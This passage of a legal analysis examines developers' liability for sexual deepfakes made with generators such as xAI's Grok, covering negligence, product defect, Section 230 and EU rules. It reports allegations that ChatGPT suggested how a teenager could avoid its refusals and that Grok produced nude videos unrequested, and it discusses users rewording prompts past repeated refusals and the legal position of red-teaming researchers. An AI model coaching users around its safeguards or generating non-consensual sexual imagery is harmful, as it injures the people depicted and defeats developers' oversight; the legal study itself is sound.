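Both decisions concerned where a dispute should be heard, but their reasoning could also apply to other parts of the terms. A user who never agreed to the terms did not agree to the list of forbidden uses or the indemnity clause either. The decisions do not bind a court in Texas, though, and the result depends on what each user saw. X's terms, which are separate from Grok's, have held up better in court. In Berger Montague's class action, xAI says that three plaintiffs each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms. KQED,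 a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the company also pointed to three judges in the district who had enforced X's Texas clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that xAI produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens.

Harwood would have trouble claiming that he did not know the rules. If he opened several accounts, he went through the sign-up process several times, and he learned from Grok's refusals that his requests were forbidden. But he would not have learned from a refusal that he had promised to pay xAI's legal bills, so he could have known he was breaking a rule without ever agreeing to the indemnity.

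The refusals could also both help and hurt xAI. They show that the filter detected what the user was trying to make, which supports the company's claim that it took care. But if the same user eventually succeeded, they also show that the system detected a dangerous series of requests and allowed it to continue. An automatic log does not prove that any employee knew about the user, but a company that keeps such logs can study them for patterns. To win against Harwood, xAI may have to explain how its safeguards failed, and families suing the company elsewhere would want to read that explanation.

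The video required both the user's request and a generator that would produce it, so the user's role does not show that only one party is responsible. Tort law often holds two parties liable for the same injury. The user's conduct frees the developer only if it counts as a superseding cause, and a contract between the user and the developer cannot decide that question against someone who never signed it.

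St. Clair had an X account, but she told Fortune (2026) that X's terms do not apply to her dispute with xAI because she is suing over images made of her without her consent, not over her use of the platform. Even if xAI is right that the terms required her to sue in Texas, that does not determine who is responsible for the images.

### Researchers who break the same terms

A safety researcher who tests whether a generator will produce forbidden material may act much like the user in case B. She may open several accounts, conceal her purpose and reword requests after a refusal. Most developers' terms contain no general exception for safety researchers.

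A researcher who uses her own account is reasonably well protected against prosecution for hacking. *Van Buren* helps her as much as it helps any other user. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that researchers would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by creating fake profiles on job websites against the sites' terms. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should decline to charge good-faith security research. The policy defines this as work on a security flaw or vulnerability, and it is unclear whether a generator's failure to block requests to undress someone counts as one. Neither the rulings nor the policy would protect a researcher who used stolen credentials, as in case C.

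Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study generative AI, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. That reasoning is some further evidence that section 1201 has little to do with case B.

Contract law gives researchers much less protection. The developer can immediately suspend a researcher's account, which may end the study, and can sue for breach of contract. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it collected posts from the platform for reports on hate speech. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. He relied partly on a California law that lets defendants end such suits early. X's terms now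 direct disputes to Texas, where federal courts do not apply the state's equivalent law. The group later estimated that Grok had generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, an estimate cited by Tech Brew and many others.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Some companies already authorise testing through invitations or reward programmes, but the companies choose who takes part and what may be tested. Researchers who have not been invited still depend on the company's goodwill. An invitation cannot make it lawful to generate CSAM, so testing for that material needs separate legal authority.

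## Negligence and product defect when misuse was foreseeable

The person shown in the video can sue the developer in tort, regardless of what the user agreed to. She will usually claim negligence and product defect, and the company will answer both claims by arguing that the user committed a deliberate crime and should pay the damages himself. Whether American courts accept this argument depends largely on why the company's conduct was careless.

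### What she must prove in negligence

A negligence plaintiff has to show duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty can be hard to establish, because American courts do not generally require a company to protect strangers from criminals. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court let stand a ruling that the US Olympic Committee owed no duty to young athletes whose coach had abused them. But that rule applies to defendants who merely failed to step in, and a company that creates the danger owes ordinary care to the people it endangers. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the same court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent teenagers racing after a disc jockey. One of them forced another car off the road and killed its driver.

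Because a generator makes the harmful video itself, its position seems closer to the radio station's than to the Olympic Committee's. In its January 2026 class action, Berger Montague similarly pleads a duty owed to "individuals whose photographs it alters". *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) adds that sexual deepfakes are now so common that no developer can call their victims unforeseeable.

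A developer breaches its duty of care if a reasonable company would have taken more care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose an extra check on finished videos would cost $200,000 a year and stop 40 sexual videos of real people, each causing $20,000 of harm. The check would prevent $800,000 of harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If a further check costs the same but stops only five more videos, it prevents only $100,000 of harm, and leaving it out is not negligent. Juries seldom calculate like this, and nobody has a reliable price for the harm. Still, under this test a safeguard can fail without anyone having been negligent.

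She must also prove that the missing precaution would have made a difference. Berger Montague's complaint lists the safeguards that Grok allegedly lacked and claims that with them the deepfakes "would never have been created". That is plausible in case A, where the user makes one plain request, but harder to prove in case B, because a user who got past six refusals might have got past a seventh. She would do better there to point to a measure that would have stopped further attempts, such as suspending the account. The developer gains little by arguing that the user could have used a rival's generator instead, since courts ordinarily ask what caused this video, not what else the user might have done.

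Damage may be the hardest part. The woman who brought the January suit says that more than a hundred people saw the altered picture in three days. She claims distress, fear for her job and about five hours of unpaid time off work, but no physical injury. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues concede that product-liability law usually compensates emotional harm only when it follows from a physical one. Courts adopted that limit to stop an unmanageable number of people from suing over one event. The article argues that the victims of a deepfake are an obvious and limited group, the people whose images someone used.

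Texas courts may reject negligence claims that rest on emotional distress alone. In *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993), a man had secretly filmed himself having sex with a woman and shown the tape to friends. The Texas Supreme Court threw out her award because Texas recognises no general duty to avoid negligently causing emotional distress. Plaintiffs can still sue for invasion of privacy and intentional wrongs, which is one reason they plead those claims as well.

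### When a crime breaks the chain

An intentional crime is the standard example of a superseding cause. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway spilled petrol in a street in Louisville and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway should have expected people to smoke nearby, so it would be liable if the man had been careless. It would not be liable if he had meant to start a fire, because it did not have to expect arson.

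An exception applies when the risk of the crime is what made the conduct careless. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train carried a young woman past her station, and the conductor let her walk back through an area known to be dangerous, where two men attacked her. Virginia's highest court held that their crime did not relieve the railway of liability, because its alleged negligence was exposing her to such an attack. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise the common law for judges, adopted the same exception. Texas follows it too. In *Nixon v. Mr. Property Management* (1985), the state's supreme court let a family sue the owner of derelict flats where a stranger had attacked a child. The owner had left the flats open, in breach of a city ordinance.

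Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues illustrate liability for foreseeable misuse with a loaded gun left in a playground. The person who left it is liable if a child fires it, because that risk is the reason not to leave guns in playgrounds. The analogy is somewhat generous to plaintiffs, since a gun in a playground is useful to nobody, while most people who use a video generator do nothing wrong with it.

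*James v. Meow Media* (2002) is more favorable to developers. After a 14-year-old shot and killed three girls at a Kentucky school, their parents sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that he had used. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claims. It thought his reaction to the material was too idiosyncratic for the companies to have foreseen, and it regarded the shooting as the kind of deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation.

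That ruling is a doubtful guide to generators for two reasons. First, millions of people played the games and one of them did this, whereas The New York Times, cited by Berger Montague, estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. Second, a generator produces the material that injures the person depicted, whereas the games did not supply the weapon.

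### Cases A, B and C

The exception almost certainly applies in case A. Safeguards exist because people will ask for sexual videos of others, and here someone asked and the service complied. Sometimes there may be no intervening crime. According to the January complaint, a reporter who tried Grok's video tool in August 2025 received topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

In case B, the developer's repeated refusals make its conduct look better but don't strengthen its argument that the user's misuse was a superseding cause. A company that builds a filter against nudification cannot easily claim that it never expected anyone to ask for nudification. If it also hired outsiders to attack the filter before release, it expected people to try to get around the filter. Courts ordinarily require that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so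 an unusually ingenious prompt would probably not change the result.

That does not make the developer liable in case B, because the court must still decide whether the developer breached its duty of care. If the safeguards were reasonable, the developer was not negligent and the court does not need to consider superseding cause. If they were not, the developer can hardly use the fact that the user defeated them as an excuse, because the user's persistence is the risk they should have covered.

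Case C depends on what the stolen credentials gave the user. If an honest customer would have obtained the same video, the theft makes no difference, and the case should be treated as A or B. But a developer may relax its filters for business customers it has checked, so a thief who steals one of their accounts gets access that the public doesn't have. The developer can then argue that it had no reason to guard against a theft from its customer's systems. That argument is stronger than any available in case B, but it weakens each time somebody steals credentials for this purpose, as Microsoft alleges the Storm-2139 group did.

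### OpenAI's argument in Raine

The clearest example of a developer citing circumvention in its defense is a case about a text chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence and defective design. In its November answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had violated its terms by getting around its protections. It attributed the harm at least partly to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". The parents allege that ChatGPT had suggested how he might avoid its refusals. Both accounts come from pleadings and are not court findings.

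Misuse generally defeats an American product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A term of use that forbids bypassing safeguards is some evidence that the company did foresee it.

The person who died in *Raine* was also the person who allegedly got around the safeguards. Many states, including California, reduce damages in proportion to the injured person's own fault, so OpenAI's argument could lower an award even if it does not defeat the claim. A developer could not reduce damages this way against a woman whose photograph a stranger uploaded, because she was not at fault.

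### Whether the generator is a defective product

A product claim is attractive because it focuses on the design rather than what the company's staff knew or intended. However, the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, and a generator on a remote server is not tangible. But courts have begun to treat software as a product. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite a Florida ruling that the Lyft app is a product, and a magistrate judge's recommendation to reject Grindr's argument that its app is not one.

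The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the company's service, died by suicide. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway denied nearly all of the defendants' motions to dismiss. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* welcomed the result. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case or an appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

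Her distinction works fairly well for a video generator. The lack of a check on finished videos is a feature of the software, and so is a function that posts the result publicly. A developer would reply that the plaintiff really objects to one particular video, which is expression. *Garcia* did not involve a crime by a third party, so it helps decide whether a generator is a product but hardly helps with superseding cause.

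California has two tests for a defective design, which its supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under one, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Although a user who wanted a sexual video got what he expected, California also protects bystanders, and someone who posts a holiday photograph does not expect the website's own software to show her undressed in public. The court later confined this test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, which may exclude arguments about how a filter works.

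The other test weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, taking account of any safer design that was feasible. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, California requires the company to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Texas instead requires the plaintiff to prove that a safer design was affordable and technically possible, and that it would have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. Rivals' products are good evidence of feasibility, which is why Berger Montague describes how OpenAI and Google filter training data, prompts and finished images. Those safeguards can serve as evidence even though they sometimes fail, because a safer design does not have to be perfect.

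Failure to warn is the weakest of the product theories. The user in case B has already learned from six refusals what he would learn from a warning, and the person depicted may never visit the service to see one. The theory makes more sense for people who post their own photographs on a platform with a built-in generator. If X had told them that any stranger could have Grok alter their pictures, some might have made their accounts private.

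### What the plaintiffs allege against xAI

No court has found that xAI was negligent or that Grok is defective. What follows, apart from the rulings, is what the plaintiffs say.

The January class action, in the federal court for northern California, alleges four defects in Grok:

- it had no safeguard to ensure that people appeared in sexualised images only with their consent;
- it was built in a way that led it to create such images;
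- it posted them in public itself; and
- it could not delete its own posts when the person depicted asked.

The complaint quotes xAI's published instructions for Grok, under which the model has "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless told otherwise. It also alleges that X had been full of sexual deepfakes since at least June 2023, when one had drawn 21 million views. If that is true, xAI will find it very hard to argue that it could not have foreseen how X users would use an image editor.

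The suit now has four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Three say Grok altered pictures they had posted on X. The fourth, who is not alleged to be an X user, says her father used Grok to sexualise images of her as a child, and those images never appeared on X. Her claim cannot rely on Grok's public posting, so it tests more directly whether the generator alone was defective.

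Three teenagers in Tennessee brought *Doe 1 v. X.AI* in the same court in March. They allege that someone used an app running on xAI's model to make sexual images and videos of them (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). If so, xAI can argue that the app's operator, a separate business, was responsible for the safeguards.

The plaintiffs amended the complaint on 7 July, adding Stability AI as a defendant and two new plaintiffs who say men they knew had used Grok directly. One of the two was 14 in the photograph, taken at her eighth-grade graduation, according to their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser. The firm also says that 90% of xAI's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children were useless to police because they omitted information about the user. An incomplete report could have given an offender more time to make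 and trade other images, but it could not have caused the images it describes. The plaintiffs would have to prove causation separately for that later injury. The suit also relies partly on federal statutes that let victims of certain crimes sue, and those claims have different requirements from negligence.

National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists the claims in Ashley St. Clair's suit as defective design, defective manufacture, failure to warn, negligence, public nuisance, unjust enrichment, deceptive business practices, intentional infliction of emotional distress and breach of statutory privacy rights. She sued only the company, not the users who wrote the prompts. If the Texas rule in *Boyles* governs her case, the last two claims may matter more than the negligence claim.

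In Arkansas, several families are suing over images of their children. According to Potts Law Firm, one suit, in the Eastern District, seeks damages for emotional distress and invasion of privacy. The firm's fourth suit, filed in August in the Western District, concerns a 16-year-old boy.

Two later complaints bear more directly on what xAI knew. A proposed class action in California alleges that the company reuses abusive images to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. On 18 November, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued over pictures in which Grok had allegedly removed her hijab and put her in lingerie. She says she reported the pictures and X hid them only from her, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Harm that continues after a report is easier to blame on the company,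 because by then it knows about the particular picture rather than having to guess what users might do.

Jess Asato's claim in London raises the same issue of causation, which English lawyers call *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for damage that escaping young offenders did to yachts. Lord Reid said that a later act breaks the chain of causation unless it was very likely to happen. xAI argues that it did not determine what users typed, which would make the intervening act theirs. Asato replies that the company rewrote the prompts and published the results, which would make much of the act xAI's own.

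### The rulings so far

The judges have mostly ruled on where and how the cases will proceed. On 30 July the judge in the January class action let the plaintiffs remain anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September he refused to pause the case or send it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In July, however, a New York judge declined to delay the transfer of St. Clair's suit to Texas while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's, 2026, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*).

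None of the suits against xAI appears to have produced a ruling on a motion to dismiss by early December 2026. Such a ruling would be the first real test of the superseding-cause argument, but a limited one, because the judge would assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and decide only whether they amounted to a legal claim. Whether a crime was foreseeable is usually a question for the jury, so xAI may find it difficult to get the cases dismissed on this argument alone. Section 230 immunity is a separate ground for dismissal.

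### A proposal for manufacturer liability, and the objections

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want courts to treat a generator as defective if people can use it to make sexual deepfakes of real individuals anonymously, immediately and without trace. Under their proposal, a developer could avoid liability by recording who made each such video and embedding that information in the file. It could also prevent the use of real people's likenesses, for example by accepting only written descriptions, not uploaded photographs, for sexual content. A developer that had reasonably done these things would not be liable even if a user still harmed someone.

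The developer would therefore normally be liable in case A and not in case B. According to the article, determined users will get past any safeguard, so the aim is "friction", meaning small obstacles that deter the many people who make such videos casually. If a developer fell short, a victim could claim its profits instead of damages, which would avoid having to put a price on her distress. She might get what the company saved by leaving the safeguards out or, on a harsher view, everything it earned from the unsafe product.

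The article is unclear about whether a sexual output should be traceable, should not show an identifiable person, "or possibly both". If traceability alone were enough, a developer could let users make sexual videos of real people as long as it kept a record of who made them. The victim would then have to sue the user, and the article argues that users seldom have the money to pay. The proposal makes sense only if blocking real people's likenesses is the main requirement and tracing is a supplement.

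Over-blocking is a serious objection to holding developers liable for foreseeable misuse. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 requests involving a person's likeness are prohibited. At the rates OpenAI measured for Sora 2 (98.4% of prohibited videos caught, 2.4% of harmless ones blocked), the filters would stop 984 prohibited videos and 2,376 harmless ones. A developer that pays damages for the 16 it misses and nothing for the 2,376 has a financial reason to make the filters stricter still, which would block more harmless videos by film-makers, health educators and artists. Unlike strict liability for every video that gets through, a negligence standard limits this effect, because a jury is supposed to count the lost harmless videos as part of the burden of stricter filtering.

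Developers also object that a generator is a general-purpose tool, and xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool". Nobody sues a camera company over a voyeur's photographs. But a developer that runs its own service handles every request and can refuse it, while a camera company cannot see what its customers photograph. The objection is much stronger for a model that users run on their own computers. It is also stronger for a generator that people seldom misuse than for one with a "spicy" mode.

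The free speech objection is stronger than Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues allow. They discuss the First Amendment mainly for political deepfakes, where they expect liability to fail. But nudity and sexual satire can be protected speech too, and since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court has treated damages awards as government action that the First Amendment limits. A jury's view of what is "unreasonably dangerous" is a vague standard for deciding which pictures a company may help people make.

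The objection is weakest for non-consensual sexual images of real people. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a criminal ban on sharing private sexual images even under the strictest constitutional test. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in September 2026 to suspend Minnesota's newer ban on nudification tools and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech.

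Legislation could give developers a clearer standard than a series of jury verdicts would. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let individuals and attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court for defective design and failure to warn.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

EU legislation has already settled some questions that American courts are still considering. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still govern earlier products, so the new directive does not cover the images that Grok made in January.

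The Directive defines software as a product, which under its preamble includes AI systems and software used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, but the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

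In judging that, a court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product. The preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances" and gives the examples of an inattentive machine operator and a child. Neither example involves deliberate abuse, and a developer will argue that a user who makes NCII is acting unreasonably by any standard. The claimant can answer that the test is the safety the public may expect, and that a bystander may expect a commercial generator not to depict her nude on request. The wording supports both readings, and the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to choose between them.

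The Directive is much clearer about third parties. Under Article 13, a company's liability is not reduced or removed because someone else's act contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness in a product, which is deliberate wrongdoing and fairly close to circumventing a safeguard. A court may reduce compensation only for the injured person's own fault. Once a claimant has proved that a defect in the generator helped to cause her injury, the developer cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming the user, although it may try to recover the money from him afterwards. National courts could still accept some of the old argument about intervening crimes when they decide whether she has proved the causal link.

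The Directive also makes proof easier. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. It must presume the same if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

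The largest obstacle is that the Directive covers only death, physical injury, "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, damage to property and loss of data. According to the preamble, an invasion of privacy does not trigger liability by itself. If a user posts a sexual video of a woman and she develops a diagnosed depressive illness as a result, she can claim, and national law may then add compensation for her distress. If she is humiliated and frightened but not ill, she cannot use the Directive, however defective the generator was. She would have to rely on data-protection law or her country's ordinary law of civil wrongs, where the developer can again argue that the user alone is to blame.

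## Making content versus hosting it

A company that qualifies for Section 230 can win a lawsuit even if it was careless, so an American court may never decide whether its generator was negligently designed. European law gives hosts a similar but weaker protection. Both protections cover content that someone else provides, not content the company makes itself, and a video generator makes content on other people's instructions.

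### The elements of Section 230

In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, read Section 230 as protecting a defendant from liability when three conditions are met. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, which includes almost any website or app. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the content, and someone else must have provided that content.

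Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted nude photographs of her on Yahoo. The court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim over Yahoo's failure to remove them. But it let her pursue a claim that an employee had promised to remove them, because that claim treated Yahoo as a party to a promise, not as a publisher. Ashley St. Clair might try a similar argument. Baldocchi reports her allegation that Grok promised to stop making sexualised images of her and then made more. A court would first have to accept that a chatbot's reply can count as a promise by its company.

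The third element matters most for a generator. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same content, and a company that is partly responsible for creating it is not protected just because the user is too.

Courts use the "material contribution" test to decide whether a company contributed enough to unlawful content to lose Section 230 protection. The test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the site for those questions, because they contributed materially to the alleged housing discrimination. Section 230 did protect it for a blank box in which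 users wrote whatever they liked. The company must contribute to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting the spelling in a libellous post does not meet the test, but deleting "not" from "he did not steal the painting" does.

### Who provides a generated video

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, make the same "neutral tool" argument as xAI, but about generators that write advertisements. They argue that the output depends on what the user types and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Applied to a sexual deepfake, the argument is that the generator only carried out the instructions of a user who chose the person, asked for the nudity and knew that she had not consented.

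Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from another law firm, relies on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for recommending Islamic State content. The case is weak support because the Court was interpreting an anti-terrorism law, not Section 230, and the content existed before Twitter recommended it.

The opposing argument is that a user who asks for a nude video of a woman supplies only a sentence, and the system makes the video. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a video counts as a digital forgery only if it looks authentic to a reasonable viewer, and the generator supplies that realism. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the law does not protect a chatbot's output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues say it does not protect companies that develop generators either.

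This second argument is stronger because the statute covers anyone responsible "in part" for creating the content, and the system generates the video even when the user chooses its subject. The answer would be different if a user uploaded an existing sexual video and asked the system only to sharpen it, because everything unlawful in the result would have come from the user.

### Rulings on generated content

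The closest ruling so far is about advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over Facebook and Instagram advertisements that drew them into a fraud involving a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images for advertisers. On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

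The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of Seeborg's reasoning. A Reuters journalist had asked Meta's AI tool for an advertisement offering 10% weekly returns. The tool produced one and added lines of its own, including one about earning "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed a scammer's "inspiration" to write such lines, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

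The same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithm had promoted similar advertisements. He found the targeting tools "content neutral on their own", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. Under these two rulings, a company may lose its protection by generating unlawful content but not by recommending it. Other courts may disagree about recommendations, which the Third Circuit treated as the platform's own speech in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024).

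*Bouck* has limited authority because Seeborg assumed that the investors' allegations were true, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. He also dismissed the case in June (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction*, 2026). He reasoned that if Meta had helped make the false advertisements, the suit was in substance a securities class action, which federal law does not allow investors to bring under state law. Investors in two related cases have appealed against dismissals on the same ground (Mealey's, *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta*, 2026). The appeals court could decide those cases without mentioning Section 230.

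Lawyers also disagree about how broadly *Bouck* applies. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) suggests that Section 230 may not cover anything new that a model creates. Baran and colleagues emphasise the words and images that the tool selected without the user requesting them. On that narrower reading, a developer could argue that the user requested the nudity. But a photograph of a clothed woman does not show her naked body, so the generator has to invent it. The developer's position is worse if it added sexual details that nobody requested, as Jess Asato alleges xAI did by rewriting prompts.

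Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), another case about scam advertisements, in which Judge P. Casey Pitts had refused to accept Meta's Section 230 defence at an early stage. Pitts is now hearing Berger Montague's class action against xAI. His decision in *Forrest* suggests he will want evidence of what Grok contributed before he accepts that it is neutral.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* argues that a developer that invokes Section 230 risks a ruling that its output is not speech, in which case it would also lose First Amendment protection. The two defences are also hard to combine, because Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's content, while a First Amendment defence usually treats the output as the company's own speech. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* notes that no court had explicitly extended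 Section 230 to generated output. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over statements by its chatbot Bard, according to Claims Journal (2026).

A developer that loses on Section 230 in California must now wait to appeal. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon (2026) object in *Section 230* that early dismissal was the law's main benefit. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* of long and costly suits against services of every size. If Pitts rejects the defence, xAI may have to hand over logs and test results before an appeals court considers whose content Grok's images are.

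### Whether circumvention helps the developer

When a user gets around the safeguards, the developer has a stronger argument that it wasn't to blame for the video than that it didn't create it. *Roommates.com* distinguished websites that encourage or require unlawful content from those that merely allow it, and the six refusals in case B are good evidence that the developer did not encourage the user. But the definition of a content provider has no exception for one that tried to avoid creating the content. Once the request succeeds, the generator makes the video just as it does in case A.

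The wording of a prompt can count against the developer. The Next Web reported that xAI alleges Harwood "designed misleading prompts". If a prompt hides its purpose, it doesn't contain the sexual content, so it is harder for the developer to argue that the user supplied that content. The argument is stronger when the user spells out every detail, but such a request should also have been easier to refuse.

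A plaintiff might add that a system capable of refusing requests is not a passive conduit. The developer can fairly respond that Congress passed Section 230 partly to overturn *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court held a service responsible for its users' posts because it moderated them. Courts should hesitate to make filtering a legal risk again. But a video the company generated does not become someone else's content because the law protects the company's decision to filter, or because someone used a stolen login, as in case C.

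### The exception for federal crimes

The exception for federal criminal law names the laws on obscenity and child sexual exploitation, as well as the section of the communications code to which Congress later added the TAKE IT DOWN Act's offences. A federal prosecutor can therefore charge a platform that commits one of these crimes even if its users supplied every video.

State prosecutors have less freedom, because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, including criminal ones. Minnesota's nudification law expressly preserves Section 230. Private plaintiffs cannot easily use Section 230's exception for federal criminal law either. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that the exception covers only prosecutions, not civil suits based on criminal statutes. That ruling could affect the Tennessee teenagers' claims against xAI under such statutes. *US lawsuit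 over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes their case as a possible test of Section 230.

### X as both generator and host

Swift (2026) asked in the first days of the Grok image scandal whether a generator is the creator of its images or only their host (*Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*). X's owner can be either, depending on how an image reached the public.

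Some users tagged Grok's account under someone's photograph and asked for an edit, and Grok posted the result as a public reply. One plaintiff says Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days, according to KQED. In these cases, the same corporate group made and published the images. X Corp., the subsidiary that runs the platform, might argue that xAI is a separate company and so "another" content provider. But xAI says that users determine the content, so both companies would be denying responsibility for images their joint feature produced. If X Corp. helped build that feature, it is probably responsible "in part" for the images.

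When users make a video in Grok's separate app and upload it to X themselves, X Corp. has a much better claim to be only a host, although xAI still has to answer for generating the video. If the video comes from a rival's generator, X is an ordinary host. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces a ruling that Section 230 barred claims against X over commercial pornography that users had posted.

X described itself as a host when it challenged Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, the judge summarised X's account of its role as "uninvolved, backseat". She rejected X's Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that the law threatened it, and so did not decide how Section 230 applies to deepfakes. X's description is believable for videos that users upload, but not for replies from Grok.

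### The 48-hour removal duty

A host keeps its Section 230 protection even after someone complains about content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that AOL was protected even though a man had told it repeatedly that posts about him were false. Since 19 May 2026, however, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

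The person depicted, or someone acting for her, must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

The removal requirement applies to public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for content from users, and to services that regularly publish NCII. It plainly covers X. It probably does not cover a generator that returns videos privately to each user, but it might cover one with a public feed. The requirement uses the same definition of an intimate image as the criminal part of the Act, so the Act does not require X to remove Grok's bikini pictures.

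The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty. Baldocchi notes that a breach counts as an unfair or deceptive practice, which exposes the platform to civil penalties. The Act does not let the person depicted sue over a missed deadline. Platforms could argue that Section 230 shields them from the FTC too, because the Act left that section unchanged. That argument looks weak, since it would leave a newer and more specific law with almost no effect.

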